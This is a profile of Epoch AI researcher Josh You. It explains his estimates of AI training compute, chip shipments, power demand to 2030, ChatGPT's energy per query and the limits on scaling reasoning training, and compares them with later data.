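# Josh You: career and work at Epoch AI

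## Background, arrival at Epoch AI and role

Josh You is a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on artificial intelligence (AI) and forecasts its development. Much of his work is estimating figures that AI companies do not publish, such as how many specialised chips they own, what they spend on computing and how much electricity a chatbot uses to answer a question. He publishes the results as datasets, short statistical notes and longer signed essays.

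Little about his earlier life is public. According to his Epoch AI profile, he has a degree in computer science and mathematics from Carleton College, a liberal arts college in Minnesota, and worked as a software engineer and a content writer before joining Epoch AI. The profile doesn't include dates or employers' names. Some news articles call him Joshua You.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered information on hundreds of machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, they thought the industry had too much "hype and vibes" and too little rigour. After the success of a 2022 paper on trends in computing power, they turned the project into an organisation, whose founding the *2022 impact report* dates to April 2022. Its researchers study what drives AI progress (chips, data, money, electricity), test what AI models can do, and model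 the effects on the economy. Epoch AI doesn't advocate policies, but it takes commissions. Epoch AI's *For press* lists collaborators including a British government department and two of the developers it studies, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The *2024 Impact Report* counts 229,000 yearly users of Epoch AI's website and notes citations by the heads of Microsoft and Google and by the US bureau that administers export controls.

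### Terms and units

Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, is expensive. In a note for Epoch AI, Josh You put spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI models need so many that the totals are written as powers of ten. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and Josh You, 2024) set the threshold for a "large-scale" model at 10²³ FLOP, which then cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

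Training produces a model. A computer program runs through a large body of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Epoch AI compares the energy used to train the final version of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to a year's supply for a town of 4,000 Americans. Beyond the final training run, developers also use compute for experiments, failed attempts and models they never release.

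In early 2025, Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* that a typical ChatGPT query took about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity.

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. A document of 100,000 tokens is roughly 200 pages long, according to ZME Science.

Two rules of thumb connect these quantities, and Josh You uses both. When a model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each active parameter (each parameter that takes part in handling that token): one multiplication and one addition. Inference therefore costs roughly

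2 × active parameters × tokens.

For an answer of 500 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters, this comes to 2 × 100 billion × 500, or 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training needs a further calculation for every token, to work out how each parameter should change, and that calculation costs about twice as much as the first. The total for training is therefore roughly

6 × active parameters × tokens.

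In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, Josh You used the training formula to check whether training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 65 trillion tokens could take 10²⁶ FLOP. He multiplied 6 by 100 billion by 65 trillion, got 3.9 × 10²⁵, and objected that 10²⁶ FLOP would require well over 100 trillion tokens. (The formula gives about 167 trillion.) The arithmetic is simple, but the parameter and token counts are hard to find because the leading developers rarely disclose them.

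Chips need a common unit too, because companies use many different kinds. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. In November 2026, Venkat Somala and Josh You used the unit to measure shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with the semiconductor company Broadcom. They estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of that year, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, or an average of 2.5 H100s per TPU. Counting only the chips would have understated the growth. The number of TPUs rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, while their total computing power doubled because Broadcom was shipping more powerful versions.

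### The dated record, 2024 to 2026

Josh You was not on the seven-person founding team that Epoch AI, then called Epoch, named in its launch announcement.

The earliest firm date for his name is 5 April 2024, when he appears as a co-author of the report on large-scale models. Rahman and colleagues tried to find every AI model above 10²³ FLOP. They checked the top performers on benchmark leaderboards and all models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also ran keyword searches in 15 languages other than English and read the top 100 results for each term. The Chinese searches were the most fruitful. Where a developer had not stated how much compute a model took, they estimated it. They found 81 models above the threshold, 43 from American organisations and 19 from Chinese ones, and another 86 that might be above it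 but lacked confirmed details.

The credits at the end of the report list Josh You as one of four people who searched for models and one of three who estimated their training compute. This is good evidence that he was doing substantive research for Epoch AI by the spring of 2024, and that the work was much like what he does now. The credits don't show whether he was an employee, a contractor or an outside collaborator at the time.

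The next, much weaker piece of evidence is an acknowledgement in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, which estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In the first version, dated 31 May 2024, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) thanked two people for help with data collection and cost checks, and "Josh You for copyediting". This shows that he edited a colleague's prose, a job closer to content writing than to data analysis, within two months of publishing research under his own name. It does not establish that he was employed at Epoch AI, because authors often thank outsiders, and the same passage includes thanks to the computer scientist David Patterson, who was not on Epoch AI's staff.

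In August 2024 he co-authored *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a long study of whether electricity, chips, data or other limits would stop the growth of AI training. Epoch AI counted it among its main outputs of the year. It was his second major byline in five months, so he was clearly more than an occasional contributor to the organisation's research, though a byline doesn't show the terms on which he worked.

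On 12 February 2025, ProPakistani's *ChatGPT's Energy Consumption is Lower Than Expected* (2025) called Josh You "a data analyst at Epoch AI", as did Windows Central's *Shockingly, ChatGPT doesn't consume as much power as previously thought*. Both outlets drew on the same interview with the technology site TechCrunch, so they count as one piece of evidence. His LessWrong profile is better evidence because he used the same title there himself. Together, these sources show that he had an ongoing position at Epoch AI by early 2025.

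His title changed from data analyst to researcher at some point in the year or so before March 2026. That month, Epoch AI's staff page, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, listed him as one of three people with the title "Researcher", a step below the several "Senior Researchers". He had the same title in Epoch AI's list the following month. The change may have been a promotion or just a new name for the same job; Epoch AI has not explained it publicly.

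No known public record shows when or how Epoch AI hired him. In its *2023 Impact Report*, Epoch AI announced that it had hired David Owen and Robi Rahman, his two co-authors on the April 2024 report, and "multiple data contractors" whom it did not name. He is not among the named hires, which is weak evidence that he was not yet on the permanent staff but no evidence about whether he was a contractor. For 2024, Epoch AI gave only the number of new hires, which was ten.

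### What the role involves

A good part of the job is data collection. Epoch AI's database of notable AI models dates from its volunteer days, and Owen and Rahman's documentation lists Josh You among more than thirty people who have gathered entries. Rahman and Owen's documentation for the AI hardware database lists him among eleven contributors. His share looks larger in the database of AI companies, which covers revenue, funding, staff and compute. It lists only four collectors, and he and Venkat Somala wrote the documentation. The lists are undated and don't show how much each person did, so they can't establish how his responsibilities grew.

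In 2024, Epoch AI added more than 1,200 models to its databases but only a little over 170 estimates of training compute. Estimating a model's training compute evidently takes much more work than finding out that the model exists. Rahman and colleagues had run into the same problem, and had to leave prominent models such as Claude 3 and the video generator Sora out of their main count for lack of information.

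He also writes up findings from the data. The ten most recent items on his Epoch AI profile date from April to November 2026, and he wrote four of them alone. Five of the ten are Data Insights, short Epoch AI pieces that each present a single finding, usually with a chart and a note on method. Two announce new data tools, covering which companies own the world's AI chips and which use them. The other three are newsletter essays.

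The essays leave more room for opinion. *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) introduced Epoch AI's newsletter as less formal than a full-length paper, with each issue on one carefully chosen topic. Josh You's contributions cover more than chip counts. In April 2026 he wrote about what the war in Iran meant for AI, and concluded that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail the growth of computing capacity, though it could slow the construction of data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf states. The essay is best read as an informed forecast, since no dataset could settle the question.

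Josh You also helped colleagues with Epoch AI's dataset of AI data centres, which was built by Ben Cottier, Yafah Edelman, Rohan Parekh and others. Epoch AI thanks him along with several other staff members and collaborators. It does not specify how he helped, and the dataset should not be credited to him.

Josh You's informal forum comments show how he reasons when data are lacking. On LessWrong, he doubted that OpenAI had used anything close to 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4o. Some participants had estimated the size of the training run from how much hardware OpenAI probably had, which he thought was a bad method. He argued that OpenAI was short of chips and had other valuable uses for them, so its ability to do a run of that size was poor evidence that it had done one. He thought improvements in the later stages of training were a more natural explanation for why GPT-4o was better than its predecessor.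 He said that a disputed claim about the size of a newer model, GPT-4.5, did not quite make sense to him, but that he was less sure it was wrong.

In another online exchange, he named seven organisations whose work substantially overlaps with Epoch AI's, among them METR and Artificial Analysis, which both evaluate AI models, and the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University. In his personal view, describing and forecasting AI is far too large a task for any one organisation. He wrote that he would welcome more "competitors" and did not want anyone interested in Epoch AI's topics to stay away because they seemed "covered". He was confident that people could make many good criticisms of Epoch AI's work and produce much better analyses of the same questions.

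## Joint research on whether AI training can keep growing

By 2024, the compute used in the largest AI training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether that pace was physically possible for the rest of the decade. Its authors are Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Ben Cottier, Josh You, Edu Roldán, Pablo Villalobos and Ege Erdil.

They concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 did in 2019. They thought such a run would need roughly $200 billion of hardware, and they did not predict that any company would pay for it.

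### Four limits on a training run

The authors considered four possible limits on training: electrical power, chip production, data and communication delays between chips. They estimated the largest training run each would allow by 2030. For power and chips, they also had to estimate how much of the supply one company could devote to a single run, which they expected to last two to nine months.

Few of the inputs were known precisely, so the authors gave each one a low, middle and high value. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from those ranges and combined them. Some inputs were correlated. For example, slow progress in chips went with longer training runs, because a developer has less reason to finish quickly if better hardware is not coming soon. The ranges in Epoch AI's report are 80% intervals, so the authors thought there was about a one in five chance that the true value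 lay outside them.

| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | (a limit on speed, not supply) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

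The paper predicted that power would run short first, followed by chips. Its figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP matches the existing trend. The largest runs of 2024 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth multiplies that by about 4,000. The paper therefore found that the trend could probably continue until 2030 before any of the four limits stopped it.

**Power.** The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, but the rest of the server nearly doubles that, and cooling and other overheads add another fifth. The total is about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts (MW) for all 16,000.

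A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. The authors expected three changes to reduce the power it needed. Chips would do four times as much computing per watt. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but take about half the power to process. Runs would also last three times as long, spreading the same energy use over more time. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3). Multiplying 27 MW by 5,000 and dividing by 24 gives about 5.6 GW, which the authors rounded to 6. All US data centres together then drew about 20 GW on average.

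To see whether a company could get that much, the authors projected that US data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. They assumed that one company could put 26% of that, about 8 GW, into a single training run. The 30 GW is very sensitive to the growth rate because it is the difference between two large numbers. The authors thought growth of 10% to 30% a year was achievable. If other uses still needed 60 GW, 10% growth would leave only about 11 GW for AI, while 30% would leave more than 130 GW.

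No single site was likely to offer more than about 5 GW, so the largest runs might have to use several data centres at once. Even if an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre around the country connected the sites, synchronising them would take about a tenth of a second per update, fast enough for a run far larger than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

**Chips.** The chipmaker TSMC had plenty of capacity for making the processors. Two million H100s, the top of the range expected for 2024, would use only about 5% of its production lines of that generation. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the packaging step that joins the two. Capacity for both was expanding quickly, and the authors projected chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. In their middle case, one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, several times what 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires.

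**Data.** The authors estimated that the public web held about 500 trillion tokens of text. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, this text would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters. The training formula then gives 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is less than half of what the trend requires. Images and video could make up the difference, but the authors were unsure how many tokens to count for them. They allowed for anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second of video and called this "an extremely rough guess". This uncertainty helps explain why the range for data is the widest of the four. They left out AI-written text, which might extend the supply much further.

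**Communication delays** limit the size of a training run, however many chips a company buys. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and within each batch the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the model. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond a certain size a run cannot finish in time. The authors estimated this limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, well above the other limits they thought likely to matter by 2030.

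### The share of chips in one run

The 26% share is among the weakest inputs, and it affects the estimates for both power and chips. The authors gave it a range of 16% to 40%. They thought Google had the most AI chips at the start of 2024, with about a third of the world's total, and assumed that a company could use 80% of its chips for training.

The 80% figure assumes that a company uses equal amounts of compute for training and inference in 2029. If training compute grows fourfold in 2030, while running the 2029 models takes as much compute as training them did, training takes up four fifths of the total. This leaves no compute for experiments or for training smaller models. According to a press report cited in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training in 2024, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. Training would have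 been half of the total, even counting every model.

Josh You's later work also casts doubt on the 26% figure. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), he estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for all purposes. Google owned about a quarter, but he guessed that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used less than half of that. On these estimates, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind could have put 26% of the world's AI chips into one training run. OpenAI could not have reached the 16% lower bound even by putting all the compute it used into that run.

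The assumption could still be right by 2030, because the leading developers are growing faster than the industry. Josh You gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their joint share doubles in two and a half years. If the actual share is half of what was assumed, the largest feasible run is also halved, which at fourfold annual growth is a delay of only six months.

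### Forecasting power demand for EPRI

A year later, Josh You worked on a related question for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American nonprofit that does research with electricity companies. According to the August 2025 paper, if training kept growing, the largest run would draw 4 to 16 GW of power in 2030, up from 100 to 150 MW in 2025.

EPRI published the paper, which Epoch AI prepared under contract. The last page lists "Joshua You, Data Analyst" and David Owen as the principal investigators. Josh You's title therefore changed to researcher between August 2025 and March 2026.

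He and Owen split the growth in power demand into three parts:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency).

In one example based on past trends, compute grows fourfold a year, while training runs become 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient. Power demand then grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27, a year. That is close to the actual growth since 2018, which was about 2.2-fold a year.

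For the years to 2030, they made these assumptions:

- **Compute** would grow 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9.
- **Energy efficiency** would improve by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for nine leading ones. The higher figure adds the switch to 8-bit numbers.
- **Run length** would grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Many runs already lasted about 100 days, and in a fast-moving field a very long run loses to one that starts later on better chips with better methods. Earlier research had put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

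A simulation over these ranges gave growth in power demand of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a middle value of 2.6. Starting from a trend line that stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, five years of growth at these rates would raise demand to between about 4 GW and 16 GW. xAI had already used a data centre with a capacity of about 150 MW for Grok 3, and starting from that figure would nearly double both ends of the forecast.

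The main reason to expect power demand to grow faster than before is that training runs are lengthening more slowly. If developers can't train for longer, they need more chips at once to keep compute on its trend. But they might instead accept slower growth in compute, and Josh You and Owen acknowledged that this could undermine their calculation. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so the power forecast depends heavily on how developers respond. For this reason, the EPRI paper also simply extends the historical trend, which ends near the bottom of the 4 to 16 GW range.

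Unlike the 2024 report, the EPRI forecast doesn't account for limits on the electricity supply. Epoch AI warned in its summary that so much growth might not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. The two studies give similar figures for the largest run, but this is weak confirmation because both extend the same trend in compute and divide it by expected gains in efficiency and run length. The 200-fold increase in power in the 2024 report works out to 2.4-fold a year, which is within the EPRI forecast's range.

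Their estimates of the total supply differ more. The 2024 report estimated about 30 GW for AI in the United States in 2030. In the EPRI paper, four projections based on chip production and company investment ranged from 30 to 70 GW, and Josh You and Owen thought more than 50 GW was possible. They cautioned that none of the four projections was robust evidence about the end of the decade.

### Comparison with data from 2026

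Data from 2026 can show only whether growth is on course for 2030. In a September 2026 summary of its main findings, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 appeared about a year after the 2024 report and used ten times as much compute as the largest run known when the report came out. Fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029.

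There is much less evidence for the period after mid-2025. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run more than a year after its release, which could mean that growth had slowed or that companies had stopped disclosing enough to estimate it. Josh You noted in May 2026 that Epoch AI had limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Training compute also doesn't rise with every new model. A September 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page found that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

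According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. This is near the low end of the growth rates in the EPRI forecast. In June 2026, Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at one site was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs also become 10% to 20% longer each year, the computation used by a run that fills the largest site would grow 3.6- to 3.9-fold a year, slightly slower than the 4.2-fold growth that Josh You and Owen assumed.

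In absolute terms, the sites are ahead of the forecast. The September 2026 summary listed a data centre of about 1.1 GW that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, and by November Epoch AI considered SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee the largest in the world. At the EPRI growth rates, the largest training run would need only 300 to 500 MW by September 2026 and reach 1 to 2 GW in 2028. A company could therefore have powered a 1 GW run at one site about two years early. This doesn't show that anyone did, since companies also use large sites for inference and smaller training runs.

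Chip production has been within the range projected in 2024. That year's report projected that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year and the performance of each new chip by 44%, so new computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the actual rate since 2024 at about 2.5-fold, based on an October 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You.

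Companies have also had less need to spread training runs across the country than the 2024 report might suggest. In October 2025, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described how a 10 GW run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but they expected developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

### Collaborators and departures

Neither the 2024 report nor the EPRI paper lists individual contributions, so there is no basis for crediting Josh You with particular calculations in them. His co-authors included Sevilla, Epoch AI's co-founder and chief executive, who was first author in 2024, and Owen, who had already worked with him on the April 2024 survey of large-scale models.

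Two of the 2024 co-authors, Besiroglu and Erdil, left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Matthew Barnett, another Epoch AI researcher, joined them. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reported on 23 April 2025 that Barnett had already left Epoch AI and that the other two planned to stay "for another month or so". Earlier that year, Erdil had also helped Josh You with his estimate of ChatGPT's energy use.

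Josh You has no known joint publication with Barnett. In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect the economy. Its nine authors include Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, but not Josh You. However, a footnote in the EPRI paper refers readers to an essay by Barnett on why more efficient algorithms may lead companies to spend more on compute.

His recent co-authors are a different group. Venkat Somala, who also worked with him on the chip datasets, co-wrote four of the latest publications on You's Epoch AI profile, and Luke Emberson co-wrote two. Juniewicz and Lynette Bye each co-wrote one.

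## Estimating what companies do not disclose: ChatGPT's energy use and the growth of reasoning training

In two essays from 2025, Josh You made estimates on subjects about which companies had published almost nothing. For both, he chose a reference case, found public figures to substitute for the missing ones, multiplied them together and compared the result with other evidence. The first essay is about how much electricity ChatGPT uses to answer a query. The second is about how long AI developers could keep scaling up a new kind of training, known as reasoning training, tenfold every few months.

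### The energy used by a ChatGPT query

At the start of 2025, people commonly claimed that one ChatGPT query used about 3 watt-hours of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. In his February essay for Epoch AI, Josh You estimated that a query used about 0.3 watt-hours. He credited Alex Erben and Ege Erdil with substantial help on the research and calculations.

His reference case was a 500-token text answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, running on Nvidia H100 chips. The calculation has four steps:

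1. **Computation.** By the inference formula, 500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion active parameters is 10¹⁴ FLOP.
2. **Chip time at full speed.** An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the answer needs about 0.1 seconds of one chip's time.
3. **Chip time in practice.** Chips that serve chatbots run far below full speed, largely because of delays in moving data to and from memory. At 10% of full speed, the answer needs about 1 second.
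4. **Energy.** Each chip, with its share of the server and the building, draws up to 1,500 watts, and on average about 70% of that. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 watt-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 0.3 watt-hours.

The 1 second is a single answer's share of the chip's time. A user waits longer than that because the chip works on many answers at once.

Of these inputs, only the chip's specifications are well documented. OpenAI had not published the rest, so Josh You guessed them, usually on the high side. His guess for the number of active parameters is probably the weakest. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion total parameters, within a factor of two. He took the upper end, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter were active, because GPT-4o is probably a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. In the mixture-of-experts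 models he cited, the ratio of total to active parameters ranges from about 3.6 to almost 20. At the highest ratio, GPT-4o would have just over 20 billion active parameters, and the energy estimate would fall below 0.1 watt-hours.

The answer length was also generous. In a large dataset of chatbot conversations, the average response was under 270 tokens, and he allowed 500.

He supported the 10% utilisation figure with market prices. Many companies sell access to Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. At full speed, an H100 that rents for $2 an hour could generate a million tokens for 22 cents. The average price was $3.50, about 16 times as much, which suggests that the chips do only a small fraction of the work they could. The ratio implies utilisation of about 6% rather than 10%, but the Llama calculation uses 8-bit numbers, which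 an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the ChatGPT estimate. The two estimates are closer in computation per second, at about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for Llama and 10¹⁴ for ChatGPT. If the sellers' profit margins are large, the chips are busier than the prices suggest, and each answer takes less energy.

He based the 70% power figure on measurements by researchers at Microsoft's cloud business, who found that chips drew 60% to 80% of their rated power while answering queries. Another team had measured only 25%, but its system handled 558 requests an hour and, unlike commercial services, did not process them in groups.

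Depending on the assumptions, Josh You's calculation could give anything from 0.1 to 4 watt-hours per query. The older estimate of 3 watt-hours is within the range he thought possible, but he considered it much too high for a typical query. The researcher Alex de Vries derived that figure in 2023 from an outside estimate of ChatGPT's computing costs, which assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) of output per query. Reducing the output to 500 tokens cuts the energy for generating it by a factor of four. Most of the remaining difference comes from assuming fewer active parameters (100 billion instead of 175 billion), newer chips and servers that run below maximum power.

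Long inputs can still make a query use much more energy. A language model relates the tokens of its input to one another, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the input's length. Josh You estimated about 2.5 watt-hours for an input of 10,000 tokens, roughly a long magazine article, and almost 40 for 100,000 tokens. The model stores the results, so processing a document takes this energy only once, even if the user asks several questions about it. More efficient methods almost certainly existed, since Google already accepted inputs of over a million tokens, but he did not know whether OpenAI used them.

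Models that reason at length before answering were another exception. Josh You put five questions from his own chat history to GPT-4o and to two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. The reasoning models generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. He called this a rough check, and he thought reasoning models were still much less popular than GPT-4o.

At 0.3 watt-hours each, the billion messages that ChatGPT users sent every day would need an average of 12.5 MW. The 0.3 figure doesn't include the energy used for training, which took 20 to 25 MW for about three months for a model like GPT-4o.

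### How the energy estimate compares with later figures

PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy* reported the estimate and its main uncertainties. Its headline also equated the energy use of a ChatGPT query with that of a Google search. That comparison is shaky because the search figure, also 0.3 watt-hours, came from Google in 2009, and Josh You had not tried to update it.

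In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the average query" used about 0.34 watt-hours (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain his method, so it is unclear whether the average covers images, long documents and reasoning models, or whether it includes cooling. In August 2025, Google reported a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Google is the only leading developer to have explained its method in detail, according to Brainpool's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference*. A median can be well below an average because a few very long queries raise the average but barely affect the median.

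Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) described Altman's figure as corroboration. The figure supports the order of magnitude, which was the point in dispute, but it cannot confirm the separate inputs. A model with half as many active parameters, running at half the utilisation, would produce the same 0.3 watt-hours. Better support comes from a 2026 Microsoft Research study in *Joule*, which also built its estimate from components. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Inference Energy*, the study found a median of 0.31 watt-hours for a typical chatbot query and 3.91 for long, reasoning-style responses. Hannah Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* also describes the published numbers as converging on about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical text query.

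Epoch AI's own figure has since doubled, but the newer one includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gave this figure as 0.6 watt-hours for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot. The increase therefore doesn't show that answering a query takes more energy than before. Ostrovsky also wrote that AI agents such as Claude Code use much more energy than chatbots because they take in more text and reason for longer, so a typical chat message is now a poorer guide to AI's energy use than it was in early 2025.

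### A disputed estimate of GPT-4o's training

In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5*, Josh You disputed another participant's estimate that GPT-4o's training took 10²⁶ FLOP. The participant had started from a data centre building with 32,000 H100s, which would deliver that much compute in three months at 40% of full speed, for about $140 million. The estimate also assumed about 100 billion active parameters, which GPT-4o's low price suggested, and the participant gave a range of 45 to 65 trillion training tokens.

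Josh You checked this with the training formula and found that even the top of that range gives only 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The participant admitted using the token count for a different kind of model and replaced it with 150 trillion tokens, or five passes over 30 trillion. That gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the original claim. The check exposed a real mistake but didn't settle the question, because the participant could change the token count.

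### When reasoning training would reach its limit

In May 2025, Josh You used similar methods to make a forecast in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, an essay for Epoch AI about the training stage that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. After pre-training on a large volume of text, the model attempts difficult problems, and reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts it using feedback on its solutions. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and said that o3 had used ten times as much training compute.

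OpenAI had shown that tenfold figure on a chart without saying which compute it meant. Josh You argued that the chart almost certainly counted only reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model trained with so little compute in total would probably have done very badly.

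OpenAI had not disclosed the absolute amount of compute used in reasoning training for either model. Josh You used DeepSeek-R1 as a stand-in because this Chinese model had scores similar to o1's and its developer was more open. Erdil had estimated that R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. The largest training runs had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP across all stages, and that total was growing about fourfold a year.

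The table shows what happens if reasoning training starts at R1's level and grows tenfold every four months, while the largest total training compute starts at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Months from start | Reasoning training, in FLOP | Largest total, in FLOP | Total ÷ reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 167 |
| 4 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 26 |
| 8 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| 12 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | below 1 |

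The last row is impossible because reasoning training is part of total compute and can't exceed it. Reasoning training reaches the total after about 11 months, in the spring of 2026, and can then grow only as fast as total compute. Josh You used a range of three to five months for each tenfold increase, so the two would meet 8 to 15 months after the start. He concluded that they would probably converge by 2026.

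An error in the starting point matters little, since a gap ten times wider would delay convergence by only five months. The growth rate matters much more, and it came from a single comparison between two OpenAI models. If growth were tenfold a year, closing the same gap would take more than five years.

Other evidence on the starting point was mixed. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had used about 10²³ FLOP for the RL stage and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 10²⁰, and both scored well on benchmarks. But both had first been trained on worked solutions, many of them generated by other reasoning models, so their compute use was a poor guide to how much a pioneering model needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that spending $1 million on the RL stage instead of $0.1 million brought "huge gains", and that companies were working towards spending hundreds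 of millions. Josh You took this as a sign that nobody had yet spent that much.

He was less sure how the limit on compute would affect the models' abilities, and wrote only that progress "may slow down after this point as well". OpenAI's charts suggested that each tenfold increase in reasoning compute brought a roughly similar improvement, so slower growth in compute should mean slower gains. But he acknowledged that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case progress could continue. It could also stall early if developers ran out of suitable problems, or if skills learned in mathematics and coding did not carry over to less clear-cut work.

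Some press coverage lost this distinction. TechRepublic's headline, *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025), presented a possible slowdown at an uncertain date as a firm prediction, although the article quoted his more careful wording. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* correctly reported the fourfold limit as a limit on compute.

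### How the forecast has held up

The evidence on compute is limited but mostly supports the essay. In July 2025, two months after the essay, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that the model had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. That October, the philosopher Toby Ord discussed the chart in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) and thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from the same ratio. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than for pre-training, though this is weak evidence about the largest training runs.

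Developers may have good reason to keep shifting compute towards RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula for the best division of compute between pretraining and RL, and found that RL's share should rise as total compute grows. This is an extrapolation from the formula, so it is weaker evidence than a disclosure by a developer.

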